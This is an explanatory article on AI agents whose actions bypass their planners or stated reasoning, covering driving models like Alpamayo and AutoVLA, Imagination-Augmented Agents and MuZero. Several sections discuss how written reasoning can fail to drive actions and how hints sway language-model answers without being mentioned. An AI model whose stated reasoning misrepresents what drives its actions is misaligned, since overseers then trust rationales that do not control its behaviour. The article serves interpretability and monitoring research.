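# How AI agents can act without using their planner or world model

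## What it means for an agent to bypass its planner

An AI agent is a program that takes in observations, such as camera images, and chooses actions, such as steering commands. Some agents have a part that their designers label as the planner, which is meant to work out future actions but may not actually do so. People often inspect this labelled planner to learn what an agent will do next or why it did something. This is informative only if the agent's action depends on the plan they inspect. A bypass is a route by which information relevant to the decision reaches the action without passing through that plan.

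The trajectory that NVIDIA's driving model Alpamayo-1.5 outputs does not always match its written reasoning. The model takes in camera images and the car's recent motion, then generates a sentence of reasoning, such as that it will nudge right because a stopped truck blocks the left side of the lane. It then outputs a trajectory, which is a list of positions for the car over the next few seconds. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) collected 155 scenes in which the sentence committed the car to the left or the right. The trajectory ended on the stated side in 71 of them, slightly worse than a coin toss. For AutoVLA, another driving model, the trajectory matched the stated direction in 66 of 74 scenes from the same set of recordings.

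Some of the mismatch between a car's reasoning and its trajectory may come from how it is measured. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026), a paper on checking one against the other while the car drives, notes that the reasoning is often relative to the scene, whereas the trajectory consists of raw coordinates. It treats this difference as the main obstacle to such monitoring. For example, a car that nudges left inside a lane that bends right can still end up to the right of where it started.

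A model's stated decision can match its driving without having much influence on it. When Manalu and colleagues replaced AutoVLA's stated decision with one from another scene, the trajectory moved on average 11 centimetres more than when they only reworded the decision. Blanking the cameras moved it by 2.58 metres. Replacing the decision in the same way moved Alpamayo-1.5's trajectory by 48 centimetres, compared with 3.28 metres for blank cameras. AutoVLA's stated decisions matched its driving well but had little influence on it, while Alpamayo-1.5's matched badly and had somewhat more influence. The likely explanation for AutoVLA is that the camera images produce both the sentence and the trajectory, so the two agree without one controlling the other.

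A person can check a sentence of reasoning, but can't do much with millions of raw activations. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), NVIDIA's paper on an earlier model in the Alpamayo family, lists run-time safety cross-checks, monitoring and human-readable rationales among the advantages of reasoning in text. NVIDIA also uses the reasoning of a later model, Alpamayo 2 Super, in its safety validation. But if the text doesn't control the car, reassuring text is no reason to expect safe driving.

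### The parts of an agent

The vocabulary for these agents comes mostly from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns from a numerical score called reward. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) gives the standard definition of a policy as a function that takes the agent's current state and returns an action, or a probability for each possible action. The agent doesn't have to look ahead under this definition, so a policy can be a plain reflex.

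A value function estimates the total future reward from a state. If r0, r1, r2 and so on are the rewards at successive steps, the value of state s under a given policy is

V(s) = the expected value of r0 + γ·r1 + γ²·r2 + …

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. A second version, Q(s, a), gives the same total for an agent that starts with action a and follows the policy afterwards. An agent with a good Q can act well by taking the action with the highest number. Its choices then reflect the future, but there is no plan to inspect, because the estimate compresses everything that might happen into one figure.

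A world model is a learned part of an agent that predicts the result of an action, such as the next state, the reward or the next video frame. The agent can use it to search, trying out actions inside the model before taking one in the world. The simplest kind is forward search, in which the agent considers every action, every state that might follow, every action from there, and so on to a fixed depth. A value function estimates the reward beyond that depth. The agent then takes the first action on the best path, observes the result and searches again. Readable output is whatever an inspector sees of the planner or world model, such as this tree of imagined futures.

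A policy prior is a network that proposes actions directly from the current state. Most searches need guidance about which branches to try, and the prior supplies it. In MuZero, a game-playing agent from DeepMind that searches with a learned model, the prior guides the tree search. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also ran versions of MuZero that took their actions straight from the prior, without search. The same network can therefore be part of the planner or replace it.

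The last two parts, the hidden state and the skip connection, are features of neural networks. A hidden state is the internal activations a network carries from layer to layer or, in a recurrent network, from one time step to the next. It can summarise past observations and can also hold something like a plan, even in a network with no module named planner. A skip connection carries a signal past one or more layers or modules. In the common residual form, the network adds a layer's input x to its output h(x), giving x + h(x), so x passes through unchanged when h(x) is zero. When a skip connection spans a whole planner, the parts downstream receive the observation as well as the plan.

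*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung et al., 2025) uses one workable test for planning. The agent must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and be influenced by them when it acts. An agent that bypasses its planner may fail the third condition, because it could form excellent plans and evaluate them correctly but then act on something else.

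### Two arrows into the action

Let X be what the agent observes, P the plan and A the action. The planner computes the plan from the observation, P = g(X). The rest of the agent computes the action from the observation and the plan, A = f(X, P). The causal graph therefore has two paths from X to A, X → P → A and X → A.

Alpamayo-R1 has this graph by design. It arranges images, past motion, reasoning and trajectory in a single sequence, where each element can depend on everything before it. The trajectory can draw on the reasoning, the images, or both, and the trained weights determine how much it uses each.

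To measure the mixture one needs a definition of how much of an effect takes each path. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a text that dates from 2001, gave one that works for systems of any form. One of Pearl's examples is a dispute over discrimination in hiring. An applicant's sex may affect hiring indirectly, through qualifications, but the court wants to know whether the employer would have decided differently had the sex been different and everything else the same. For an agent whose observation changes from x to x', the corresponding quantities are:

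Total effect = f(x', g(x')) − f(x, g(x))

Direct effect = f(x', g(x)) − f(x, g(x))

Indirect effect = f(x, g(x')) − f(x, g(x))

The direct effect is the change in the agent's action when it gets the new observation but keeps the old plan. The indirect effect is the change when it keeps the old observation but gets the plan that the new observation would have produced.

Suppose the observation x is 0 for an empty road and 1 for an obstacle, the plan P copies it (P = x), and the strength of braking is f = 0.8x + 0.2P. When x goes from 0 to 1, braking goes from 0 to 1, so the total effect is 1. If the plan is held at 0, braking rises only to 0.8. This is the direct effect, and it means four fifths of the response bypasses the plan. If the observation is held at 0 and the plan is set to 1, braking rises to 0.2, which is the indirect effect.

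An inspector cannot tell whether this agent's plan influences its braking just by watching the agent. The plan equals the braking for every value of x, so it predicts the action perfectly, but it would do so even if the formula were f = x and the plan had no influence. To distinguish the two cases, someone has to intervene, for example by forcing the plan to 0 while the obstacle is present.

In this example the two effects add up to the total because f is a weighted sum. This is rarely true of neural networks. For example, if an agent brakes only when the camera shows an obstacle and the plan calls for a stop, f = x·P, the total effect of an obstacle is still 1, but the direct and indirect effects are both 0 because neither change is enough alone. Pearl describes a similar case, in which a patient takes aspirin only when on a certain drug, and the drug works for that patient only with aspirin.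 If instead either signal is enough to make the agent brake, both effects equal 1 and their sum is 2. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes that the direct and indirect effects do add up to the total if the indirect effect is measured at the changed input, as f(x', g(x')) − f(x', g(x)). But when either signal is enough, this definition gives the plan an effect of 0, although the plan alone could have stopped the car. Anyone who reports a single percentage for "how much of the decision goes through the plan" therefore needs to state which definition they used.

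Direct effects are easier to measure in networks than in patients. Measuring the direct effect of a new treatment requires knowing how a patient would respond to it while taking the aspirin dose they would have taken without it, and nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the treatment. With a network, an experimenter can run g on the old scene, save the plan, and feed it to f with the new scene. This combination may be unlike anything in the training data, which makes the result harder to interpret, but the experimenter can still compute the effect.

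Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, did this for language models that write out reasoning before they answer a multiple-choice question. They added a hint to the input, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a particular option, which could be right or wrong. To find the direct effect, they measured the probability of the hinted answer with the hint added but the original reasoning kept. To find the indirect effect, they removed the hint but kept the reasoning it had produced. For the professor hint, the indirect effect was distinguishable from zero in all three small models and on all three question sets. The direct effect was clearly larger in Gemma-3-4B on two question sets, while the indirect effect was larger in Llama-3-8B on two. When the prompt gave away the answer in a line of metadata, the direct effect was generally larger,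 whereas subtle marks beside the suggested option worked more through the reasoning. The size of a bypass can therefore vary within a single network, which can use its written reasoning for one kind of information and bypass it for another.

An architecture can also rule out the direct path. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) describes a network in which every influence of the input on the output must pass through a set of concept representations. There is no arrow from the input X to the output A, so the direct effect is zero by construction. This bottleneck guarantees that the intermediate stage matters, but a person may not be able to understand everything the stage carries.

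### Where the route runs

The graph shows the planner as a single box, but real agents aren't so cleanly divided. A mismatch between plan and action can arise in three situations that look alike to an inspector but call for different conclusions.

In some agents, information bypasses the module entirely. OmniDrive, another driving model, generates reasoning about the scene, but Manalu and colleagues had to leave it out of their experiments. The part that predicts its trajectory doesn't receive that reasoning, so editing the text could not have changed the trajectory. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of reasoning in autonomous driving, describes this as a recurring design in which the text and the trajectory both come from shared visual features, and the text may explain the action only after the fact. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) similarly concludes from experiments that driving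 models produce language alongside the trajectory, not upstream of it. The link from P to A can therefore be missing from an agent's architecture, or present but nearly unused.

In other agents, the information passes through the module but not through its readable output. The driving model ORION produces text about the scene, but its trajectory planner receives the embedding of a special planning token, a list of numbers from inside the language model. The component that generates the trajectory in Alpamayo 2 Super also works from the model's internal representation. The graph for these agents has a hidden state H, with one arrow from H to the action and another from H to the text or picture an inspector sees. Depending on the design, the text may feed back into H, as it can in ORION, or it may have no effect on H. If it has no effect, editing the text will leave the action unchanged even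 when H contains a detailed plan on which the action fully depends, so we can't conclude from such a test that the agent doesn't plan.

World models raise the same difficulty. The agent Dreamer can decode its internal states into pictures, but its policy receives the internal states rather than the pictures. MuZero doesn't produce pictures by default. Its model learns to predict rewards, values and policies, and its states don't have to correspond to anything a person could look at.

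In a milder form of bypass, the action depends on the text, but through something a reader wouldn't notice. Zaman and Srivastava analysed only reasoning that didn't mention the hint, and found that the hint still influenced the answer through that reasoning. Presumably the hint changed which considerations appeared in the text and in what order. However, the language model they used to sort the texts recognised only 31% of those that did mention the hint, so some of the influence that seemed hidden may have come from texts that mentioned the hint.

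In the remaining case, the planner works only during training. Murphy distinguishes decision-time planning, in which the agent uses its model to choose the next action, from background planning, in which the model generates imaginary experience and the designers train a policy on it. Dreamer uses background planning. Its policy learns from trajectories generated by its world model, and when the agent acts, the policy maps the current hidden state directly to an action. The world model still updates the hidden state, but it doesn't need to generate possible futures. PlaNet, an earlier agent from the same line of work, searched with its model at every step, so an agent with a world model may use either kind of planning.

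A trained Dreamer can produce a predicted video on request, using the same world model that shaped its policy. The video may explain a good deal about why the policy has the habits it has. But the agent made no such prediction before it acted, so the video can't give the reason for that action in the sense an inspector usually wants. This matters most in unfamiliar situations, which the planning done during training may not have covered. Hamrick and colleagues note that agents with only background planning tend to be brittle there, since they rely on the policy to generalise.

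MuZero uses search both to choose actions and to train its policy prior, which is pushed towards the results of earlier searches. Whether an agent like this plans depends on how the operator has set it to run.

### Why designers build a direct path

A bypass can be an accident of training, but it is often deliberate, most obviously to gain speed. If an agent has two actions, each with three possible next states, every step of a forward search multiplies the number of paths by six, so looking ten steps ahead produces about 60 million paths. Practical methods sample a small fraction of them, but planning at the moment of decision is still much slower than a single pass through a policy. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* says verbose written reasoning is also too slow for real-time driving. It warns that a faster model may keep the performance gained from training on reasoning but lose the link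 between reasoning and action.

Designers also want protection against a bad model. World models make errors, and these compound when the model predicts many steps ahead. They can also be accurate about the wrong things. Murphy gives the example of an image-prediction model with limited capacity, which may reduce its average error most by predicting the background well and small moving objects poorly. A planner that relies only on this model could miss a ball rolling into the road, while an agent with a direct path from the camera to the action at least has a chance to react.

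Finally, a readable plan usually contains too little detail to act on. Alpamayo-R1's trajectory consists of 64 positions, one for each tenth of a second, and no sentence about a stopped truck determines them all. The component that generates the trajectory has to get the curve of the lane and the distance to the truck from the images. A direct effect above zero is therefore unavoidable in this design and is not a fault in itself. An inspector needs to know which parts of the decision depend on the written plan and which come directly from the images. The exact curvature can come from the images without harm, but it is a problem if the choice between left and right also does, because the sentence is supposed to explain that choice.

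## Imagination-Augmented Agents: a planning agent built with a second path to action

In *Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Weber, Racanière and colleagues (2017) gave a DeepMind agent two paths to action, both shown in the paper's diagram. One uses a world model to simulate possible futures, which they call imagination. The other is a separate network that leads from the current image to the decision without any simulation. To protect the agent from errors in its world model, they let it learn how to interpret its simulations and ignore them when they didn't help.

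Most of the experiments use Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes around a small walled room onto four targets. The player can't pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there and the level may be lost. A program generated new levels throughout training, so the agent couldn't memorise solutions.

### From the image to the action

The world model takes the current image and one action, and predicts the next image and the reward. Weber and colleagues trained it in advance on games played by a partly trained agent, then froze it. Feeding each predicted image back into the model produces a simulated future, called a rollout. In Sokoban, the agent has five actions, and at every step it runs one rollout starting with each. A small network called the rollout policy picks the later actions in each rollout. It maps an image directly to an action and learns to imitate the full agent,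 so a rollout roughly shows how the agent would continue after that first action.

Next, the rollout encoder turns each rollout into a list of 512 numbers. It processes the predicted images and rewards from last to first, and its designers don't specify what it should extract. The aggregator joins the five lists end to end into one list of 2,560 numbers, the imagination code. Meanwhile the model-free path, an ordinary image-processing network, turns the current image into another list. ("Model-free" is the usual term for methods that do without a world model.)

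The two paths meet in the next layer, which receives both lists side by side. If c_ia is the imagination code and c_mf is the output of the model-free path, the layer computes

h = max(0, W_ia·c_ia + W_mf·c_mf + b)

where W_ia, W_mf and b are learned weights. Later layers turn h into a probability for each action and an estimate of future reward. Training could push W_ia to zero, which would leave an agent that acts on the current image alone. It could also push W_mf to zero, and then the agent would act only on its rollouts. The same diagram describes both agents and everything in between.

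Information from the current image can also reach the action through the imagination code, because every rollout starts from that image and most of each predicted Sokoban frame shows walls and boxes that haven't moved. So a large W_ia wouldn't prove that the agent uses predictions.

### What the rollouts add in Sokoban

The agent solved 85% of levels with five-step rollouts. A standard model-free agent, built like the direct path alone, solved under 60%, and a larger version with slightly more parameters than the full agent solved 70%. Rollouts of 15 steps raised the full agent above 90% but made it much slower. A level takes about 50 steps to solve on average, so even the longer rollouts cover only part of a solution. Weber and colleagues suggest that short rollouts help the agent avoid moves it can't undo, such as pushing a box against the wrong wall.

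Part of this gain could come from the encoder, which gives the agent a second, more elaborate way of processing the image. That might help even if the rollouts contained no information about the future. To test this, Weber and colleagues trained a "copy-model" agent. They replaced its world model with a function that returns its input, so each rollout is the current image repeated. This agent has the same architecture, number of learnable parameters and amount of computation as the full agent, but it did far worse in Sokoban.

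The copy-model control therefore rules out extra computation as the explanation for the full agent's score, so the predicted futures must have contributed something. They may have helped partly during training, by leading the agent to solutions that the direct path could then learn from. This means the control doesn't measure how much any one action in the finished agent depends on them.

The world model is crucial to Weber and colleagues' agent, as they conclude, but not to Sokoban in general. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues trained networks without a world model on the same kind of puzzle. A plain convolutional network, deeper than the one in the 2017 agent's direct path, solved 92% of test levels, and a much larger residual network solved 96%. Their re-run of the Imagination-Augmented Agent with 15-step rollouts solved 84%, less than the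 original figure, perhaps because they used a fixed set of training levels and trained the world model alongside the agent. A direct path can evidently learn to solve most Sokoban levels if it has enough capacity and a suitable training method. Giving the 2017 agent a stronger direct path might have made it rely less on its rollouts, even though the diagram would look the same.

### Good play from a faulty world model

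Weber and colleagues also trained an agent with a smaller, much less accurate world model. The model's errors accumulated over a five-step rollout until objects disappeared from the predicted images or appeared twice. The agent still played about as well as the one with the accurate model, and was ahead by the end of training. Weber and colleagues attribute the lead to luck in the initial weights, though they couldn't rule out that the noise in the predictions had helped training.

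"Imagination-Augmented Agents" compares its agent with a simpler one that has no rollout encoder or model-free path. The simpler agent scores each action by adding up the predicted rewards along its rollout, plus a value function's estimate for the final state, and favours the actions with the highest scores. It performed about as well as the standard model-free agent when given the accurate world model, but its performance collapsed with the faulty model.

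Weber and colleagues attribute this difference to the encoder, which can learn to use the first few frames of a rollout and ignore the corrupted later ones. This is plausible, but the simpler agent also lacks the direct path and the network that combines the two paths, so the comparison doesn't show which of the three made the full agent robust. Testing an agent with the encoder but no direct path would have helped separate these explanations. Each curve for the simpler agent also comes from a single training run. The direct path probably doesn't fully explain the robustness, because the full agent with faulty rollouts still did much better than the standard agent and the copy-model agent. Probably the early frames still supplied useful information and the direct path made up for some of what was missing.

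The agent with the faulty model made good moves even though boxes vanished and duplicates appeared in its rollouts. Someone inspecting those rollouts could reasonably have expected terrible moves. With the accurate model, an inspector could make the opposite mistake and credit the agent's good moves to lifelike predictions, although a similar agent makes equally good moves with bad predictions. The accurate model also had errors that people couldn't see. Its predictions looked nearly perfect, but when Weber and colleagues let a trained agent play whole levels inside the model, the agent solved 83% of them on its first attempt, compared with about 87% in the real game.

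DeepMind's presentation encouraged people to read the rollouts as reasons for the agent's moves. In *Agents that imagine and plan*, Pascanu, Weber and colleagues (2017) show a Sokoban agent with five imagined futures, highlight the one that corresponds to its move, and write that the agent uses this information to decide. But the agent simulates every possible action, so one rollout always begins with the action it takes. The rest of that rollout tends to resemble what the agent does next, because the rollout policy learned to imitate the agent. The highlighted future would therefore match the agent's behaviour reasonably well even if W_ia were zero and the rollouts had no influence on it.

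An inspector could also look at the wrong part of a rollout, because most of the benefit of rollouts was available from the predicted images alone. Weber and colleagues trained a version whose world model predicted images but no rewards. It learned more slowly, but after three billion steps it solved close to 80% of levels. The standard agent never approached that level of performance, even with as much training. Someone used to ordinary planners would probably compare the predicted rewards and assume that the agent had picked the most promising future.

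World models can still support explanations that don't assume the agent consulted them. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) uses a reversed model to predict what would have had to be different about the situation for the agent to prefer another action. These explanations significantly improved people's understanding of the agent's policy. An inspector can check one by putting the agent in the altered situation and watching what it does.

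### When the predicted future matters

The contribution of the rollouts varies a great deal between tasks, even with the same architecture and world model. Weber and colleagues tested this in MiniPacman, a small maze game with food, ghosts, and power pills that let the player eat the ghosts for a while. They trained one world model of the game and used it for five tasks with different rewards, training a separate agent on each. They report these scores after 300 million steps:

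| Task | Main source of reward | Standard agent | Copy-model agent | Full agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | Food, power pills and ghosts | 192 | 919 | 859 |
| Avoid | Surviving without eating | −16 | 3 | 23 |
| Hunt | Eating ghosts, with a small reward for pills | −35 | 33 | 334 |
| Ambush | Eating ghosts only | −40 | −30 | 294 |
| Rush | Eating power pills | 1.3 | 178 | 214 |

On the regular task, the copy-model agent beat the full agent, so improving on the standard agent there doesn't depend on prediction. The copy-model agent achieved about five sixths of the full agent's gain over the standard agent in Rush, but only 3% in Ambush. This makes sense because catching ghosts requires anticipating where they will go, while food stays where it is. The same world model simulates the same maze in every task, so a person watching the rollouts couldn't tell that its predictions were useful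 in Ambush but unnecessary in the regular game.

The Sokoban results show a similar pattern. On levels with a single box, the standard agent solved 97% and the full agent 99.5%. With five boxes, one more than either had trained on, the standard agent solved 47% and the full agent 77%. The need for foresight probably varies between positions within a level too, but the agents' average scores can't show which moves depended on it.

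### The test that nobody seems to have run

These controls all train a new agent with some part removed or made worse, so the agent can adapt to the change. Nobody appears to have published the more direct test of cutting or altering the imagination path in an Imagination-Augmented Agent after training.

In the published NIPS reviews of *Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), the second reviewer asked whether Weber and colleagues had removed the model-free path only during testing or also during training. The final paper's description implies that they removed it during training too, since the agent without that path learned its own value function and rollout policy.

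The missing test would be easy to run on this architecture. An experimenter could measure the direct and indirect effects separately by replacing one path's output with its output from a different position. If replacing the imagination code changed 10 moves out of 100, the experimenter could examine those 10 and might find that they were the irreversible pushes, where foresight matters most. Replacing the five rollouts one at a time would show which imagined futures mattered. Some of the changes might come from unfamiliar combinations of outputs, but the test would still measure the finished agent rather than a substitute.

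The same reviewer suggested an easier check: reporting how well the rollout policy plays by itself. Weber and colleagues don't give this figure. The rollout policy is a network that imitates the full agent without running any simulations. If it had solved nearly 85% of levels, most of the agent's skill would have been reproducible without looking ahead when choosing a move.

In *Thinker*, Chung, Anokhin and Krueger (2023) ran both kinds of check on a later agent, which learns which actions to try in its world model. In Sokoban, it trains with 19 simulated steps before each real move. They changed this number in the finished agent, and separately ran a base policy that had learned to predict the agent's moves without planning. Planning still improved performance significantly at the end of training. The finished agent therefore depends on its simulations for at least some moves, although it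 too has a shortcut, since it receives the base policy's recommendation for the current state as an input.

### Learning what to simulate

The 2017 agent's rollouts imitate its own policy, which doesn't necessarily produce the most informative simulations. *Learning and Querying Fast Generative Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Buesing, Weber and colleagues, 2018) describes a version that learns which futures to simulate. It keeps both paths to action and plays the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man. During training, the signal that improves the agent's actions also passes back through the encoder and the frozen world model to the rollout policy. The rollout policy then shifts towards simulations that help the agent choose. This kind of signal can't pass through a discrete choice such as "left", so the world model receives the probabilities of all the actions instead of one chosen action.

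Learning which actions to simulate helped only a little. Among agents with a deterministic world model, choosing simulated actions at random was already a strong baseline, imitating the agent was better, and learning the choice was narrowly better than imitation. All of these agents did better than one without the imagination path. An agent with an untrained world model did substantially worse, as did a copy-model agent whose rollouts repeated the current state. The copy-model agent still beat the one with the untrained model, which suggests that the world model's summary of the present was useful even without a forecast.

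Learned questions make the rollouts harder to interpret. A rollout that imitates the agent gives some idea of what the agent is likely to do, but one chosen for its information might follow a move the agent would never make, because the outcome helps it choose between two other moves. It would be wrong to read that move as an intention, even if the agent's action depended heavily on the rollout. Buesing and colleagues also designed a variant that learns to change the predicted outcomes, for example by simulating ghosts that move in an especially hostile way, so its rollouts aren't meant to be accurate forecasts.

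The most successful agents in this study used compact hidden states predicted by their world model instead of images of the future. The hidden states were also faster to compute. When Buesing and colleagues converted them into images for the agent to use, it did significantly worse than all the versions that used hidden states. World models that represented uncertainty predicted the game more accurately than deterministic ones but led to much worse agents. Buesing and colleagues suspect that five random samples of the future varied too much for the agent to learn from.

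These agents are designed to simulate before every move, whereas more recent agents built on general-purpose vision-language models can choose whether to simulate. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave nine such models, including GPT-5, a simulator as an optional tool. In Sokoban and three other interactive tasks, the simulator was a copy of the environment itself, so its predictions were accurate. Yet most models outside the GPT-5 family did worse on average in these tasks when they had access to it. Across all the tasks, which also included questions about images, some models called the simulator in fewer than 1% of cases. An inspector can see from the log when such an agent acted without simulating, but the Imagination-Augmented Agent produces five rollouts before every move, whether or not they affect its choice.

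## MuZero: how a learned policy guides and can replace the search

The policy prior that guides MuZero's tree search can also choose moves alone when an operator switches the search off. This bypass is part of the planner itself, unlike the Imagination-Augmented Agent's separate path around its simulations. Anyone inspecting MuZero's search tree therefore needs to know whether the search could have changed the move that the prior proposed, and how much worse the agent would play without the search.

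*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019) introduced MuZero, which plays Go, chess, shogi and 57 Atari video games. Its predecessor, AlphaZero, searched with a simulator that contained the rules of the game. MuZero had to learn its own model, yet it matched AlphaZero's superhuman play in all three board games.

### One search, step by step

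MuZero uses four learned functions. The encoder turns recent observations, such as the last 32 frames of an Atari game, into a hidden state. The dynamics network takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. The policy network gives each action a probability, which is the policy prior. The value network estimates the total future reward from a hidden state. (Strictly speaking, the policy and the value are two outputs of one network.)

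The agent combines these functions in a Monte Carlo tree search, where each node is a hidden state and each branch is an action. For each branch, the search stores the prior probability P, the number of visits, and the average value Q found beyond that branch.

A single simulation starts at the root, which is the hidden state for the current position. It follows the highest-scoring action at each node until it reaches an action that no earlier simulation has tried there. The dynamics network then computes the reward and the new hidden state, the policy and value networks evaluate that state, and the search adds it to the tree. If the path collected predicted rewards r1, r2, …, rn and ended in a state with estimated value v, the result at the root is

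G = r1 + γ·r2 + … + γⁿ⁻¹·rn + γⁿ·v

The search calculates the corresponding total for each branch on the path, averages it into that branch's Q, and adds one to the branch's visit count. It uses v to estimate the rewards beyond the last node, so it doesn't play the game out to the end the way older versions of this method did.

MuZero ran 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari. It then sampled its move with probabilities based on how often the simulations had visited each action at the root. The estimated values therefore affect the move only by changing how often the simulations visit each action.

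During training, MuZero plays games using this search and learns from them. It runs its model five steps forward along the moves it played and compares the predicted rewards and values with what happened. It also compares the prior with the search's visit counts at each position, so the prior learns to predict the outcome of a search without running one.

### The rule that selects actions

The score that guides each simulation is

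score(a) = Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + N(a))

where N(a) is the number of visits to action a, N is the total number of visits to all actions at that node, and c is a constant. Q rewards actions that have turned out well so far. The other term is a bonus for exploration. It grows as simulations go elsewhere and shrinks as action a collects visits of its own. Because the prior multiplies this bonus, an action with a low prior has to wait a long time for its first visit.

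Suppose there are two actions. The prior gives A a probability of 0.95 and B only 0.05, but B is better, with a value of 0.6 against 0.5 for A. Let c be 1.25 and let untried actions have a Q of 0, as in MuZero. If the first simulation goes to A, the scores develop like this:

| Visits so far, all to A | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.094 | 0.063 |
| 10 | 0.841 | 0.198 |
| 50 | 0.665 | 0.442 |
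| 98 | 0.6187 | 0.6187 (lower by 0.00003) |
| 99 | 0.618 | 0.622 |

The search first tries B in simulation 100. After that, B gets visits faster than A, but it doesn't catch up until about 500 simulations. With MuZero's Atari setting of 50 simulations, the search would never try B, and the agent would play A every time. With the board-game setting of 800 simulations, B would get about 60% of the visits.

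The example simplifies MuZero's search. Every visit to an action here returns the same value, but in a real search Q changes as the tree grows. The full rule replaces c with 1.25 + log((N + 19,653)/19,652), which with these numbers only makes B's first visit one simulation earlier. MuZero also rescales Q so that the lowest value in the tree becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. An untried action therefore starts with the same value as the worst outcome found so far, and the gap between A and B could become larger or smaller than 0.1. During training, MuZero mixes random noise into the prior at the root so that the search is more likely to try unlikely actions. If the noise raised B's prior to 0.16, the search would first visit B in simulation 16.

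Most of the delay comes from scoring untried actions as 0. If B started with A's value of 0.5 instead, the search would try it after about 20 simulations. However, when Hamrick and colleagues computed training targets for the prior from values at the root, scoring untried actions as 0 worked better than using the value network's estimate. They suggest that an agent perhaps shouldn't reinforce actions with low prior probability until it has good value estimates for them.

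After 50 simulations, the tree would contain 50 imagined futures, all beginning with A. The agent never compared A with B, even though the tree might look like the result of careful deliberation, so B's absence is no evidence that B is worse. The search does stop the agent from playing B, which it would play 5% of the time if it drew its moves from the prior. A search can therefore make an agent more consistent without examining any alternatives, and this alone could raise the score where the prior's favourite is usually right.

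### A model that doesn't have to resemble the world

As long as MuZero's model predicts rewards, values and policies well, its hidden states don't have to represent the board or screen. Researchers call a model value-equivalent if it gives the same results as the real environment in the calculations that planning requires. More exactly, take a set of policies and a set of functions v that assign values to states. A model is value-equivalent for k steps if, for every policy and every v in those sets, the expected value of

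r0 + γ·r1 + … + γᵏ⁻¹·rk−1 + γᵏ·v(sk)

is the same in the model as in the environment. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that such a model can be bad at reconstructing images and still good for decisions.

The definition depends on the set of policies. A model can be accurate about the way the agent usually plays and wrong about everything else, so it would be poor at predicting whether an unusual plan is worth trying.

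In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained a decoder to turn MuZero's hidden states into pictures of boards and screens. They did this for 9×9 Go, the five-in-a-row game Gomoku, and the Atari games Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. The decoder did not consistently change how well the agents played. The pictures were fairly accurate a few steps ahead, especially in the board games, but grew worse further into the future. In the Atari games, small moving objects such as the ball and the ghosts blurred or disappeared.

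One Gomoku search tree contained positions that could never occur in a game. In one branch, the model placed a stone on an occupied point, because MuZero checks move legality only at the root. Another branch continued after Black had won, and White then also completed a row of five. The decoded boards were blurry, but the value network still correctly favoured Black. Across 500 games, the value estimates remained accurate for about ten steps after the game should have ended. Someone who judged the search by its decoded boards would therefore underrate it, as with the Imagination-Augmented Agent's faulty rollouts.

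MuZero's training method also has a theoretical weakness when the model is random. In *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) proved that its loss, the error that training tries to minimise, can favour a wrong model over the correct one. Suppose a coin toss leads to a state worth either 0 or 1. A correct random model tosses its own coin, which disagrees with the real one half the time, so its average squared error is 0.5. A wrong model that always predicts a state worth 0.4 has an average squared error of 0.26. Training on this error therefore pushes random models towards predictions that vary too little. Voelcker and colleagues correct the loss by drawing several samples from the model and subtracting their variance.

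The original MuZero avoids this problem because its dynamics network is deterministic. In the coin example, its best prediction is a state with a value of 0.5, which is the correct average, although no such state occurs in the game. The model can therefore predict an accurate value for a state that is impossible. Voelcker and colleagues proved that a deterministic model can be enough for planning one step ahead even in a random environment, although random models still performed better in some of their experiments.

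### Switching the search off

Hamrick and colleagues measured what search contributes by using it for some purposes and not others. They trained versions of MuZero on eight tasks. Three involved controlling simulated bodies, namely Acrobot (a two-part pendulum), Cheetah and Humanoid. The others were the Atari games Hero and Ms. Pacman, the smaller maze game Minipacman, Sokoban, and Go on a 9×9 board. They scaled the scores so that an untrained agent gets 0% and the full MuZero gets 100%.

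| Version | Targets for training the prior | Moves during training | Moves when tested | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-Step | One-step look-ahead | Prior | Prior | 46.7% |
| Learn | Full search | Prior | Prior | 68.5% |
| Data | One-step look-ahead | Full search | Prior | 66.7% |
| Learn+Data | Full search | Full search | Prior | 90.3% |
| Full MuZero | Full search | Full search | Full search | 100% |

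Search helped mostly during training, by giving the prior better targets to learn from and by leading the agent into more instructive situations. These benefits were partly independent, since the version with both did much better than the versions with only one. In Sokoban, the version with only the better targets (Learn) reached 69%, the version with only the more instructive situations (Data) solved essentially nothing, and the version with both reached 88%.

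The comparison between the last two rows is the most relevant to bypasses. Both versions train in the same way and differ only in whether the agent searches when it acts, so this is a removal test, whereas the other rows are retraining controls. The median loss of about 10 points suggests that a trained MuZero can usually do without its planner.

The learned policy couldn't replace the search in two tasks. Without search, the agent kept only 32.6% of its score in Acrobot, where it has to swing a pendulum upright and balance it. In Go, it kept 55.5%, and its win rate against a strong amateur-level program fell from 72% to 40%. In the other tasks, its score without search ranged from 87.7% of the original in Humanoid to 100.3% in Hero. Few people would have guessed that Acrobot needs planning at the moment of action more than Sokoban does, so intuition about a task is a poor guide to whether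 an agent depends on its search.

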